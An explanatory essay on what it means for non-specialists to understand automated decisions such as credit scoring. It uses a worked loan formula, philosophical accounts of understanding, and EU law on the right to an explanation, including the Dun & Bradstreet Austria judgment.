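# Explaining algorithmic decisions to non-specialists: what "understanding the decision process" can and cannot mean

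## The decision system, the people who ask about it, and one worked example

An automated decision about a person is one that an organisation reaches, wholly or partly, by running a calculation on data about that person. Lenders use such calculations to decide on loans, and courts in the United States use them when setting bail. European and American law requires many of these organisations to explain the outcome in some form, but what counts as an explanation is less clear than the duty to give one. An automated decision has several parts, any of which may account for the outcome, and people asking for an explanation want to know different things.

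### From data to decision

Consumer lending illustrates the parts of a decision system well. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's (FDIC) manual for US bank examiners, describes how a bank builds and uses a credit score. The text dates from March 2007, but the steps are much the same for newer methods.

The bank, or a company it hires, starts by collecting a sample of past records, normally at least 1,000 accounts that went well, at least 1,000 that went badly, and about 750 rejected applications. A bad account may be one with a payment 90 days late or a debt that the bank wrote off. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have behaved, so the developers must make assumptions. The developers then search the records for items that separate good accounts from bad. They may start with hundreds of candidate items, which they cut to a much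 smaller group that commonly includes past credit performance, current debt, time at the present address and time with the current employer. Each possible answer for an item is worth a number of points. The table of points is called a scorecard, and the sum of an applicant's points is the score.

A score alone does not decide an application. Most scores only rank people from riskier to safer, and the bank has to compare them with actual repayment before it can read a given score as a probability of default. Management then chooses a cut-off, the score at which the bank starts to lend, by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the extra losses. It can move the cut-off later without changing the scorecard, which the FDIC describes as one of the most common adjustments when a model starts to perform badly. Some banks also define a band of scores in which an employee reviews the case.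 *CredWise* (2026), which presents a research prototype for credit decisions, points out that a probability of default may not be enough for a decision, because a reviewer may also want to know whether the result is consistent with the lender's policy.

The *model* is only the fixed calculation that turns a person's data into a score. Each input to it, such as income, is a *feature*. The *decision system* is the model together with the data that go into it, the cut-off, the organisation's policy and any human who signs off. The *decision subject* is the person the organisation is deciding about. A complete and correct explanation of the model can still leave out the part of the decision system that mattered.

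### Kinds of model and kinds of explanation

Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 articles and noted that researchers often use "explainability", "interpretability", "understandability" and "transparency" interchangeably. Three distinctions matter most here.

An *interpretable model* is simple enough that a trained person can follow its whole calculation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example from criminal justice. The model predicts a new arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise, it predicts no new arrest. A computer program derived these rules from Florida data, on which they were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial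 risk tool that uses more than 130 factors.

COMPAS is a *black-box model*, meaning one whose calculation a person cannot follow. Rudin separates two causes of this, complexity and secrecy, and secrecy seems to be the only cause for COMPAS. Based on its documentation, Rudin thinks people could follow the model if the company published it. Disclosure would do little to help people follow a model that is too complex. Even a lender may be unable to inspect the calculation behind its own refusals, because banks buy many of their models and, according to the FDIC manual, vendors are sometimes unwilling to share key formulas.

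A *local explanation* gives the reasons for one decision, and a *global explanation* describes how the model works in general. For example, "We refused you because your debts are high for your income" is local, while "We give more points to people with lower debts" is global. A person can know either without being able to work out the other.

The last distinction is where an explanation comes from. With an interpretable model, people can read the explanation off the calculation. With a black box, developers usually apply a separate method afterwards to produce a *post-hoc explanation*. In Rudin's account, this method is a second model that should reproduce most of the first model's behaviour. Because the second model is a different calculation, it may disagree with the first. Some post-hoc methods give each feature a number for its share in the score, and others describe a change that would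 have reversed the outcome.

State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) observe in *The explanation dialogues* that a formally interpretable model may still be too complex for a lay reader and need an explanation of its own. "Interpretable" describes what a trained person can do with the model, and most people who ask about a decision don't have that training.

### Five people who ask

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argued in *Interpretable to Whom?* that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is interpretable without saying to whom. They listed six roles people can have in relation to a machine learning system, including building, operating and examining it, and used a loan application as one of their examples. Five kinds of people matter most for explaining decisions to non-specialists.

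The applicant asks why the lender refused them. They may be curious, want to challenge the decision, or want to do better next time, and each reason calls for different information. If they want to challenge the refusal, they need to see whether the data were right, while reapplying requires knowing what to change. The lender may be reluctant to tell them what to change, since an applicant who knows the model well could game it.

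The employee at the counter wants to know whether the result is right for the customer in front of them. In Tomsett and colleagues' account, this employee enters the data and announces the outcome, but more senior people have already decided what follows from each score. Employees who handle complaints are in a similar position, and *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) suggests counting them with the people affected, since they have to answer those people's questions.

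A manager's question is closer to *does the system help us decide well, and at what cost?* According to *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), an organisation that deploys a system may expect an explanation to show whether the system can inform employees' decisions and reduce costs, while the people affected may want to know whether it discriminates against certain groups. The manager can learn almost nothing from one refusal, because the evidence is in thousands of cases and in who later repaid.

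Supervisors and auditors also look across cases to check whether a lender treats groups of applicants lawfully and can prove it. CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes how examiners from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, statistically analysed credit card lenders' decisions and found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white ones. The examiners then built alternative models and, for most of the models under review, found a potential alternative that appeared to reduce the gap while predicting about as well. An explanation of a single refusal could not have revealed the gap or the alternatives.

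A judge asks whether the decision was lawful. Deeks (2019), in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, notes that judges encounter algorithmic outcomes in criminal, administrative and civil cases, and argues that they should demand explanations. This request can mean two things, depending on the type of review. *Designing for Contestation* (2021), which draws on administrative law, distinguishes merits review, in which the reviewer examines the facts, law and policy and may replace the decision, from judicial review, in which the court considers only whether the process was lawful and can at most send the case back. A merits reviewer needs to know whether the applicant's data were correct and whether the outcome was right, while a court on judicial review may need to know only what procedure the organisation followed.

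One person can have several of these roles, and the list leaves some people out. The most notable omission is engineers, who have been the main readers of explanations so far. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found through interviews with organisations that mostly engineers and data scientists used local explanations, to check models before release, and that organisations seldom showed them to the people affected. Past borrowers also have a stake. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) distinguishes them from the applicant because their repayment records shaped the model but the present decision is not about them.

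For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people, including job-seekers, employment counsellors, retirees and care workers, to find out what lay people ask about an algorithmic system when nobody has chosen the questions for them. Each participant heard about either an employment prediction algorithm or a health wristband for older people, and could question a researcher before voting on whether to adopt it. The researchers counted 187 questions about the system's specifications, such as its features and errors, 89 about its use, 69 about its context and 43 about its data. Many of the questions about specifications came up only after the researchers had handed out a list of sample questions. Unprompted, people asked, for example, what the designers intended, who was responsible and what options there were for correction. Only six questions concerned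 how the system would handle a particular case, which is what a local explanation covers. However, the participants were voting on a system, and an applicant who had just been rejected would presumably care more about the particular case.

One document is unlikely to serve all these readers. *Questioning the AI* (2020) concluded from work with design practitioners that whether an explanation is suitable depends on the question being asked. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) adds that readers' needs can conflict, because regulators and auditors may require rigorous, formal documentation while end users want simplicity.

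### One loan, one formula

A small invented model makes it possible to check such claims by hand. A lender scores each applicant as follows:

**Score = 40 + income − debt share − joint penalty**

Income is in thousands of euros. The debt share is the applicant's debt payments as a percentage of income. The joint penalty is 20 points if the applicant has lived at the current address for under 12 months *and* has 4 or more credit accounts; otherwise it is zero. The lender approves applications that score 50 or more.

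The applicant has an income of 36, a debt share of 20, 8 months at the address and 5 credit accounts. Both conditions for the penalty hold, so the score is 40 + 36 − 20 − 20 = 36, and the lender refuses the loan. Without the penalty the score would be 56, enough for approval. (That the score equals the income figure is a coincidence, as is the double appearance of 20.)

The model is interpretable by any standard, and one sentence can describe all of it. The lender approves an applicant whose income figure exceeds the debt share by at least 10, or by at least 30 if the applicant has both a recent address and four or more accounts. That rule is a full global explanation of the model. For this applicant the difference is 16, and the rule together with that figure is a full local explanation of the decision.

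The example is less artificial than it may look. Income and time at the address are typical inputs in the FDIC's description, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that creditors have long used scorecards and other simple algorithms. The joint penalty is the one departure from a plain scorecard, which would give points for each feature separately. It produces what statisticians call an interaction: the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. With the applicant's income and debt share held fixed, the scores come out like this:

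| Months at address | Credit accounts | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 36 | refusal |
| 8 | 3 | 56 | approval |
| 12 | 5 | 56 | approval |
| 12 | 3 | 56 | approval |

The short stay costs nothing by itself, and neither do the five accounts.

The same refusal also shows why the model and the decision system need separate names, since the outcome can be wrong or different while the formula stays the same. If the credit file still lists two accounts that the applicant has closed, the true number is 3, the correct score is 56, and the refusal is a mistake, even though the model calculated correctly. If the lender had set its cut-off at 35, the applicant would have the loan. If the lender's policy sent every score from 35 to 49 to an employee, the outcome would depend on that employee.

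Knowing the formula also does not answer everyone's questions. The formula contains no record of who repaid, so the manager cannot use it to check whether the joint penalty identifies bad risks. The supervisor would want to know which people have recent addresses and several accounts, and whether the penalty falls mainly on a legally protected group. A judge might have to decide whether the lender may count time at an address at all.

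Real models can be much larger. In its examinations of auto lenders, the CFPB found some scoring models that used more than a thousand input variables. More inputs also create more chances for data-entry errors. Rudin calculates that if 1% of entries are wrong on a form with 130 entries, more than half of all forms contain an error. With the loan model's four entries, the same error rate would affect about 4% of forms.

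Yet some of the hardest questions about explanation have little to do with the system's size. Even when the formula is one line long, it can be hard to tell the applicant the main reason for the refusal. "You moved recently" is a defensible answer, since with 12 months at the address the score would be 56. But another applicant with the same income, the same debts and an equally recent move gets the loan if he has only three accounts. "You have too many accounts" is also defensible, but someone with just as many accounts can be approved if he has lived at his address longer. "Your income is too low" is defensible too, since a high enough income would have outweighed the penalty, but the lender approves people who earn no more than this applicant. The 20-point penalty depends on the recent move and the number of accounts together, and the formula doesn't specify how to divide it between them.

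## What it means to understand a decision

Feeling that a decision makes sense is weak evidence of understanding it. An applicant may get that feeling just from hearing "you moved recently" as the reason for a refusal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) recounts that the philosopher Carl Hempel distrusted talk of understanding because a poor explanation can relieve puzzlement as well as a good one. Henk de Regt, whose work helped revive the topic, holds that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil has argued that people overestimate how well they understand even everyday machines. They often think they know how a helicopter takes off or how pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly wrong.

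A better test of understanding is what the person can do with the information. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose defining understanding by what people are able to do. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, warns that explanations have no clear goal until someone has said what counts as understanding for their readers. On this approach, a person understands a decision to the extent that they can answer questions about it correctly, so understanding comes in degrees and depends on the question.

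### Six abilities

For the refused loan applicant, whose score was 36 against a cut-off of 50, the main abilities are these:

| Ability | In the loan example |
|---|---|
| Say which data the lender used | Income, debt share, months at the address, number of credit accounts |
| Predict the outcome for a similar case | A neighbour with the same figures but three accounts gets the loan |
| Say what would change the outcome | Four more months at the address, or two fewer accounts |
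| Spot an error in the data | The file lists five accounts, but the applicant has closed two of them |
| Judge whether the rule is a good one | Do recent movers with many accounts really default more often, and is it fair to count this against them? |
| Follow the calculation | 40 + 36 − 20 − 20 = 36, which is below 50 |

The abilities get more demanding roughly in this order, at least when the model is large, but they don't build on one another. An applicant who can name all four features may not know whether five accounts is too many or too few.

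People can also predict decisions correctly for the wrong reasons. Suppose an employee at the counter has noticed that the lender refuses most applicants in their twenties. If young people in that town move often and open several accounts, the employee's guesses will usually be right, even though age is not in the formula. But the employee would wrongly tell a 25-year-old that only getting older would help. Conversely, someone can know how to get approved and still mispredict other people's decisions. The lender may correctly tell the applicant that waiting four months will bring approval. If the applicant concludes that the lender refuses everyone who has moved recently, they will be wrong about the neighbour with three accounts.

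The applicant can spot the error without knowing the formula, by seeing the number on file and remembering that they closed two accounts. The engineer who wrote the formula would miss it, because they know nothing about the applicant's accounts. But to tell whether an error matters, the applicant has to know what the outcome depends on. For example, correcting the time at the address from 6 months to 8 would change nothing, because both figures are under 12.

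Judging the rule is different again, and raises questions of evidence and fairness that can't be answered from the formula. An economist with ten years of repayment records could find the joint penalty useless without working out a single applicant's score, while a clerk could work out scores all day without having a view on whether the rule is a good one.

### Reasons and what depends on them

The philosopher Alison Hills has given one of the best-known accounts of understanding as an ability. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, her example is someone who accepts on another person's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy. That person may have only a dim sense of how the two claims fit together. Hills says that to understand why giving is right, they need "cognitive control" over the connection, meaning the ability to draw various inferences from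 it. The refused applicant is in the same position if they can only repeat that the lender refused them because they moved recently. They know a reason, but they could not say whether the move would still count against them if they had three accounts.

Hills also thinks that understanding is hard to pass on by telling, because abilities in general are hard to pass on. If so, a refusal letter can give applicants a reason without giving them understanding. The philosopher Stephen Grimm is more optimistic. Someone who arrives late and says "traffic" seems to pass on their understanding in one word. That works because the listener already knows how traffic delays people. Most applicants presumably have no such background in credit scoring. They may not know that the number of accounts matters, let alone that it matters only together with a recent move. A letter to them has to supply some of that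 background.

Kareem Khalifa disputes that understanding takes special abilities. He argues that it amounts to knowing a correct explanation, which takes quite ordinary abilities. The disagreement makes little practical difference here, since on either view, the natural way to check an applicant's understanding is to ask them questions. How much a person must know about the mechanism is harder to settle. Bradford Skow describes someone who knows that litmus paper turned red because it was in acid, but has no idea how acid turns it red. Skow says this person does not understand why the paper turned red. Others object that this is too strict, since people who know no chemistry apparently understand why their eyes water when they chop onions. A graded list avoids having to choose between these views, because it allows for partial understanding.

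Much of the list concerns what depends on what. The philosopher of science James Woodward made this idea central to his account of explanation in a 2003 book, where he held that someone who has an explanation can say what would have happened if things had been different. Grimm applies a similar idea to understanding, which he compares to having a map of connected variables and being able to anticipate whether and how changing one will affect the others.

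A person can follow the one-line loan formula perfectly and still give the applicant the wrong income target. If the debt share stayed at 20, the applicant would need an income of 50 to reach the cut-off. The formula has income and debt share as separate figures, but the debt share is a percentage of income. If the applicant's debt payments stay at 7,200 euros a year while income rises, the share falls, and an income of 46 is enough.

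### What there is to know about a model

Computer scientists have mostly approached the question from the side of the model. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that many papers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and separated three properties:

- *Simulatability*: a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters (its fixed numbers, such as the 20-point penalty) and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time.
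- *Decomposability*: each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning of its own.
- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure, the method by which a computer arrived at the parameters. For linear models, which add up weighted features, mathematicians can prove that training ends in a single solution. For deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of small connected calculations, they had no such guarantee.

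The loan model is plainly simulatable. It is less clearly decomposable, because the number of points an extra account takes off depends on how long the applicant has lived at the address. The formula alone does not show where the 20 points came from, which may be a statistical fit to past borrowers or a manager's hunch.

Lipton doubted that any type of model is interpretable by nature. A linear model with enough inputs can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. Weights that look intuitive can also mislead, because they depend on which other features the model includes. A model may link flu vaccination with higher or lower flu risk depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Similarly, a lender may say "we give points for time at the address", but those points might shrink or change sign if the lender added another feature to its model.

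Researchers have since turned some of this into test questions. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used a survey that asked people what a formula outputs and how it behaves when one variable changes, which comes close to the second and third abilities in the table. Usage of the terms still varies, however. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps Lipton's three terms but uses "algorithmic transparency" for a calculation that is open to scrutiny from input to output, whereas Lipton's meaning concerns training, so a lender that claims algorithmic transparency could mean either.

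Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of transparency in scientific computing. *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, *structural transparency* is knowing how the code carries it out, and *run transparency* is knowing what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. A person can have each without the others. For example, cosmologists knew which model two standard software packages were meant to compute, but discovered coding errors only when they compared the results. Faults in a single run can also come from outside the program, as when cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes. Reading the code would not reveal such faults.

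For the loan, functional transparency means knowing the formula. Structural transparency would include knowing whether the program rounds eleven and a half months up to twelve, or what it does when the accounts field is blank. Run transparency would include knowing that the program read the number 5 from a credit file on the day of the decision. The applicant with two closed accounts needs run transparency, because the formula and code would not show which number the program read.

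Creel also objects to treating a traceable calculation as a transparent system. Lipton asks whether a person can step through the calculation for a prediction, but in some systems only a few paths are simple. It would be odd to call a program transparent because someone can trace the one path that immediately produces an error message. Many lending rules could be written as a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions. An applicant might easily follow the ten questions that led to their refusal and know nothing about the thousands of other branches.

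Following the calculation gives an applicant most of the other abilities in the loan example, but may give them hardly any when the model is a large neural network. Creel notes that someone with the weights and the input could trace the response of every artificial neuron in a smaller network and predict its output, yet still not know why the network classified the case that way or how much each neuron contributed.

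### Whether understanding can rest on something false

If tracing a large model explains so little, a simpler account might explain more, even if it is not exactly right. Whether that is possible is a matter of dispute. Rudin, whose case for interpretable models came up earlier, holds that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", in words that Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, quotes. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls the general worry the "rationalization objection". Step by step, it runs roughly as follows:

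1. A person understands a decision only through a true account of how the system reached it.
2. A post-hoc explanation comes from a second model, which calculates differently and sometimes predicts a different outcome.
3. Its account of the system is therefore not strictly true.
4. So a person who relies on it has a plausible story and does not understand the decision.

Fleisher accepts the second premise and rejects the first, by comparison with science:

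1. Scientists use idealisations, which are deliberate misdescriptions. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if no long-range forces acted between them.
2. Scientists nevertheless understand the behaviour of gases with the help of this law.
3. So an account can give understanding without being strictly true.
4. A simplified explanation stands to a black-box model much as the ideal gas law stands to a real gas.
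5. So inaccuracy alone does not stop a simplified explanation from giving understanding.

Several philosophers support the third step. Elgin (2023) argues in *An Anatomy of Understanding* that science uses distortions to give us understanding, so understanding a subject cannot consist only of true beliefs. She compares idealisations to a paint sample, which can show a customer what a shade is like even though it may differ slightly from the colour on the wall. According to *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, the page for his interview on the Brain Inspired podcast, De Regt holds that understanding depends on context and a person's skills, and does not require truth. Páez also puts the reader's needs first and would relax the demand that explanations be true, because explanations of many machine learning models cannot meet it.

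Other philosophers, including Jonathan Kvanvig, hold that understanding requires truth. They can accept that the ideal gas law is useful but say that its false part is only a convenience, and that all the understanding comes from what the law gets right. Michael Strevens's account of idealisation fits this reading well. The forces between molecules are too small to affect the result the scientist wants to explain, so the law can set them to zero without changing that result. A scientist who knows that the forces make no difference here has learned something true. On this reading the third step fails, because the understanding came from something true.

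The ideal gas law works for physicists because they know what it leaves out, why the omission doesn't matter for their purpose, and where the law stops working, for instance in very dense gases. A simplified explanation of an algorithmic decision is comparable only if its reader knows as much about it. Defenders and critics of simplified explanations could both accept this condition, so they disagree less than they seem to.

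An applicant given a one-line reason usually doesn't understand the decision. Suppose a lender refuses people who have lived at their address for less than 12 months and have four or more credit accounts, but tells the applicant only, "We refused you because you have lived at your address for less than 12 months." That is enough if the applicant only wants to know when to reapply, but it will mislead them if they want to advise a neighbour who has three accounts. And if the lender's file wrongly lists two closed accounts, the applicant could lose the loan because they have no reason to check the number of accounts. Adding "and have four or more credit accounts" would fix both problems. When a decision depends on a thousand features, it is much harder to find the right few words to add.

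It also matters what the explanation is for. Strevens takes the ideal gas law to explain *that* a gas expanded, but not every detail of *how* it expanded. Similarly, a simplified model that puts the applicant's score at 45 instead of 36 correctly predicts the refusal. But an applicant who used it to plan a new application would think they needed 5 more points, when they need 14.

Physicists have two further advantages over applicants. They can test the law on real gases, whereas applicants cannot run the lender's model. They also need not worry that the law omits something because it looks bad, whereas a lender might prefer not to mention such a feature. Sullivan accepts that science has never insisted on strict truth, but tries to distinguish idealisation from deceptive explanation. The objection that simplified explanations can never give understanding seems too strong, but Fleisher's reply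 shows only that they *can* give it, not that a particular letter does.

### Evidence that connects the model to the world

In an earlier article on neural networks in science, Sullivan (2022) questioned whether opacity is the main problem. Sullivan argued that the understanding we get from a model is limited mostly by *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence linking the model to the thing it represents. Here, understanding means understanding the world, which for a lender includes why some people fail to repay.

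The loan formula is completely open, but only repayment records could show whether its joint penalty identifies bad risks. Lipton describes a model that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. Anyone who concluded that asthma protects patients, and so gave them less care, would have put them in danger. Seeing the model's rule does not reveal this danger unless one also knows how the hospital treated its patients. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2025) reports Sullivan's view that, without evidence for the link between a model and the phenomenon it models, the model explains only how that phenomenon might *possibly* come about.

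This is convincing for the manager and the supervisor, who want to know whether the lender's scores mean anything, but it does much less for the applicant. Strong evidence that a black-box score predicts repayment would help the applicant judge the rule, but opacity would still prevent them from learning what to change or which entry in the file is wrong. Fleisher adds that even someone who knew exactly which features of the world a neural network tracks might remain puzzled, because those features are likely to be complex and look arbitrary. An applicant would learn little from hearing that the decisive factor was a pattern with no everyday name across 40 kinds of transaction.

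### What is out of reach for a large model

"Understanding the decision process" can therefore mean several things, some of which are too much to expect of a non-specialist when the model is large. The clearest example is working through the whole calculation. Fleisher notes that some neural networks have hundreds of billions of connections. At one multiplication per second, a person would need more than 3,000 years to work through a hundred billion of them. Models for lending can be far smaller, but even a million steps would take over eleven days without sleep, and the person would learn only how the model treated one applicant.

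Even the developers of a neural network often cannot say what a given unit contributes to the result, though they know how the units work and how they trained the network. A lender cannot explain to its customers what its own engineers do not understand. Nor can it give them a general assurance that the training method will work on new problems, at least where researchers have not proved that it will.

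Expecting a person to predict the outcome for every applicant is also too much. They may be able to predict it for a neighbour who differs from them in one way, particularly if the lender has told them that this difference matters. To predict it for everyone, they would need to know the whole model, or a summary of it that is never wrong.

Most people cannot read the program's code, and they depend on the organisation for records of what happened when it ran. They can check the entries about themselves if the organisation lets them see those entries, but they cannot check whether the software handled them correctly.

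A non-specialist cannot be expected to establish whether a large model's predictions are sound, because that takes thousands of outcomes and some statistics. But a loan applicant can argue without statistics that time at an address should not count in the decision at all.

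## What the law requires decision-makers to explain

Legislators require decision-makers to give "meaningful information", "the main elements of the decision" or "principal reasons", but leave courts and regulators to work out what a person should be able to do with the explanation. The fullest answer so far came from an Austrian dispute about a phone contract.

### The ten-euro phone contract

A mobile phone company refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract for 10 euros a month based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK wanted to know how the result had come about, and her case led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

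CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them, and to information about the consequences. The right covers decisions under Article 22, which are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 22 prohibits such decisions with some exceptions, for example where a contract makes them necessary. In that case the person can ask for a human to step in, and can give their own view and contest the outcome.

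Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". Austria's Federal Administrative Court found in 2019 that this did not enable her to understand how the company had arrived at her score. The lender in the loan example could likewise truthfully say that it weights income and debt share equally, since a thousand euros of income adds one point and one percentage point of debt share subtracts one. The applicant would still know nothing about the joint penalty that led to the refusal.

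The 2019 ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, declined to do so. It considered that Dun & Bradstreet had met its obligation, although the company had told CK nothing more since the ruling. CK went to Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to say what the company would have to disclose. The expert's minimum list was:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
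- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the other information. Together these items would let someone do nearly everything on the graded list except judge whether the rule is a good one. The intervals may be the most useful item for a lay person; in the loan example, they would reveal the 12-month threshold.

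CK had reason to check the explanation because it seemed false. The information she had received, including a score, showed that her credit standing was very good, yet the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. The Vienna court (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022) referred the case to the Court of Justice. It worried that the right would be useless if people could not verify what they were told, since any company could then give incorrect information.

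### "The procedure and principles actually applied"

On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result. The company must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, however complex the system is. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this requirement.

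The Court of Justice's clearest requirement, in the English text of the judgment, is that the person must be able to understand *which* of their data went into the decision. The Court did not require that they be able to follow the calculation. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must be able to understand *how* the company used the data, but press releases do not bind the Court.

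The judges also suggested that it could be enough to tell someone like CK how far different data would have led to a different result, which corresponds to the ability to say what would change the outcome. But they said only that the Vienna court *could* find this sufficient, so companies can presumably explain their decisions in other ways.

People can use a different part of Article 15, the right to see their data, to spot errors in it. The loan applicant who has closed two accounts would need both rights. A copy of the data would show five accounts, and the explanation would show that the number of accounts matters.

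The right to contest a decision underlies these requirements. The Court reasoned that people cannot effectively challenge a decision, or give their view of it, without understanding the reasons for it. This gives only limited help to someone who wants to argue that the rule itself is bad. The loan applicant can object to the joint penalty once they know about it, but the judgment does not oblige the lender to show them repayment records that might justify it.

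For the small loan model, a letter like this would probably be enough:

> We looked at your income, your debt payments, how long you have lived at your address and how many credit accounts you have. Your income and debts were good enough for this loan. We refused it because you have lived at your address for 8 months and have 5 accounts, and we deduct points when someone has lived at their address for less than 12 months and has 4 or more accounts. You would have got the loan if you had lived there for 12 months or had 3 accounts.

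The letter contains no formula, but the applicant could use it to predict correctly that a neighbour with the same figures and three accounts would be approved.

The words "actually applied" meant that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the real profile and the "equal weighting" result it had reported to CK. An explanation of some other calculation does not meet the requirement, even if it is easy to read.

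Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company that makes this claim must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision that generally ruled out access when it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

### What the Austrian authorities and courts did next

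The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the national court to resolve the dispute, so the Vienna court had to decide what CK should receive. Other cases show how Austria has applied the judgment.

Within two weeks, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), sent a circular to the credit bureaus' trade body announcing a high standard for explanations. The information had to concern the individual's own case, and a general description of the scoring method would probably not be enough. The authority added that it could fine companies that breached the duty to explain.

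A decision that September shows what the authority meant. An agent had applied online for an energy contract on behalf of a customer. Within about a minute, the customer received a welcome email from the supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft, and then a refusal on credit grounds. The supplier had automatically fetched a score from the credit bureau KSV1870. According to the complaint, the score was 403, on a scale where higher scores are worse. A later letter from the supplier suggested that it refused everyone who scored 400 or more.

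When the customer asked for an explanation, the supplier referred him to the bureau, KSV1870, which said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. KSV1870 sent him a list of the variables that could enter the score and said that each could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) called this statement trivial because no other kind of effect is conceivable. It was equally unimpressed by the statements that missed payments count against people and that owning more property helps.

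The authority used a 2023 Court of Justice judgment about the German credit bureau SCHUFA to decide who owed the explanation. Under that judgment, calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score in deciding whether to enter into a contract. Both companies therefore had to explain. This makes practical sense because the customer needed to know both the cut-off, which the supplier knew, and how his data had produced the score, which the bureau knew.

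The authority accepted that the supplier could automate the decision because it had no realistic alternative. By its lowest estimate, the supplier received 6,000 applications a month, and spending half an hour on each would have taken 3,000 hours, the work of about 18 full-time employees. KSV1870 could not use the contract exception because it had no contract with the customer. Its scoring was unlawful, as noyb, the privacy organisation that represented him, had argued. The authority prohibited KSV1870 from calculating scores about him for automated decisions without his consent.

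It also gave both companies four weeks to provide a proper explanation. They had to state the specific data and the mathematical and statistical principles behind the score, explain how the individual inputs affected the result, and describe what the score could mean for his contracts, in terms an average person could understand. The companies could appeal the decision. These requirements are more specific than anything in the Court of Justice's judgment. Explaining inputs one at a time is hard even for the loan model, because of the joint penalty.

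According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden in Germany found that the credit bureau SCHUFA had not explained the factors and weighting behind a consumer's score of 85.96%. A lender had rejected the consumer's loan application following that score.

In June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court narrowed who can demand an explanation (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). The case concerned a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. A lower court had ordered the credit bureau to provide an explanation because such scores *could* lead to an automatic refusal to let someone pay by invoice or in instalments. The higher court set that ruling aside, holding that the lower court should have established whether a decision had actually been made about this man and how it had affected him.

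The ruling is a sensible reading of a provision about decisions, but it makes the right much less useful for planning. In Austria, people cannot use Article 15(1)(h) to find out what their score depends on before they apply for a loan. They have to be refused first, and even then they may wait a long time. The man in this case made his first request in April 2021.

In another Austrian case, a consumer argued that the statistical criteria behind his credit score were his personal data because the bureau had linked them to him through his age and place of residence. The court ruled that such inputs fall outside the GDPR, according to *PPC Land* (*Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*). An applicant refused credit because of the average default rate in their district might therefore receive a complete copy of their personal data without seeing that rate. The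 Court of Justice may provide more guidance. *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* (Kellner and Legath, 2025) reports a new request for a ruling on automatic scoring in credit checks.

### Three overlapping rights in the EU

In addition to the GDPR, the AI Act (the EU's general law on artificial intelligence) and the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive now each contain a right to an explanation, with different conditions.

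| Provision | When it applies | What the person can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved, and about the significance and consequences |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, with serious effects that the person considers harmful | Clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
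| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A creditor's assessment of a consumer involves automated processing of personal data | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision |

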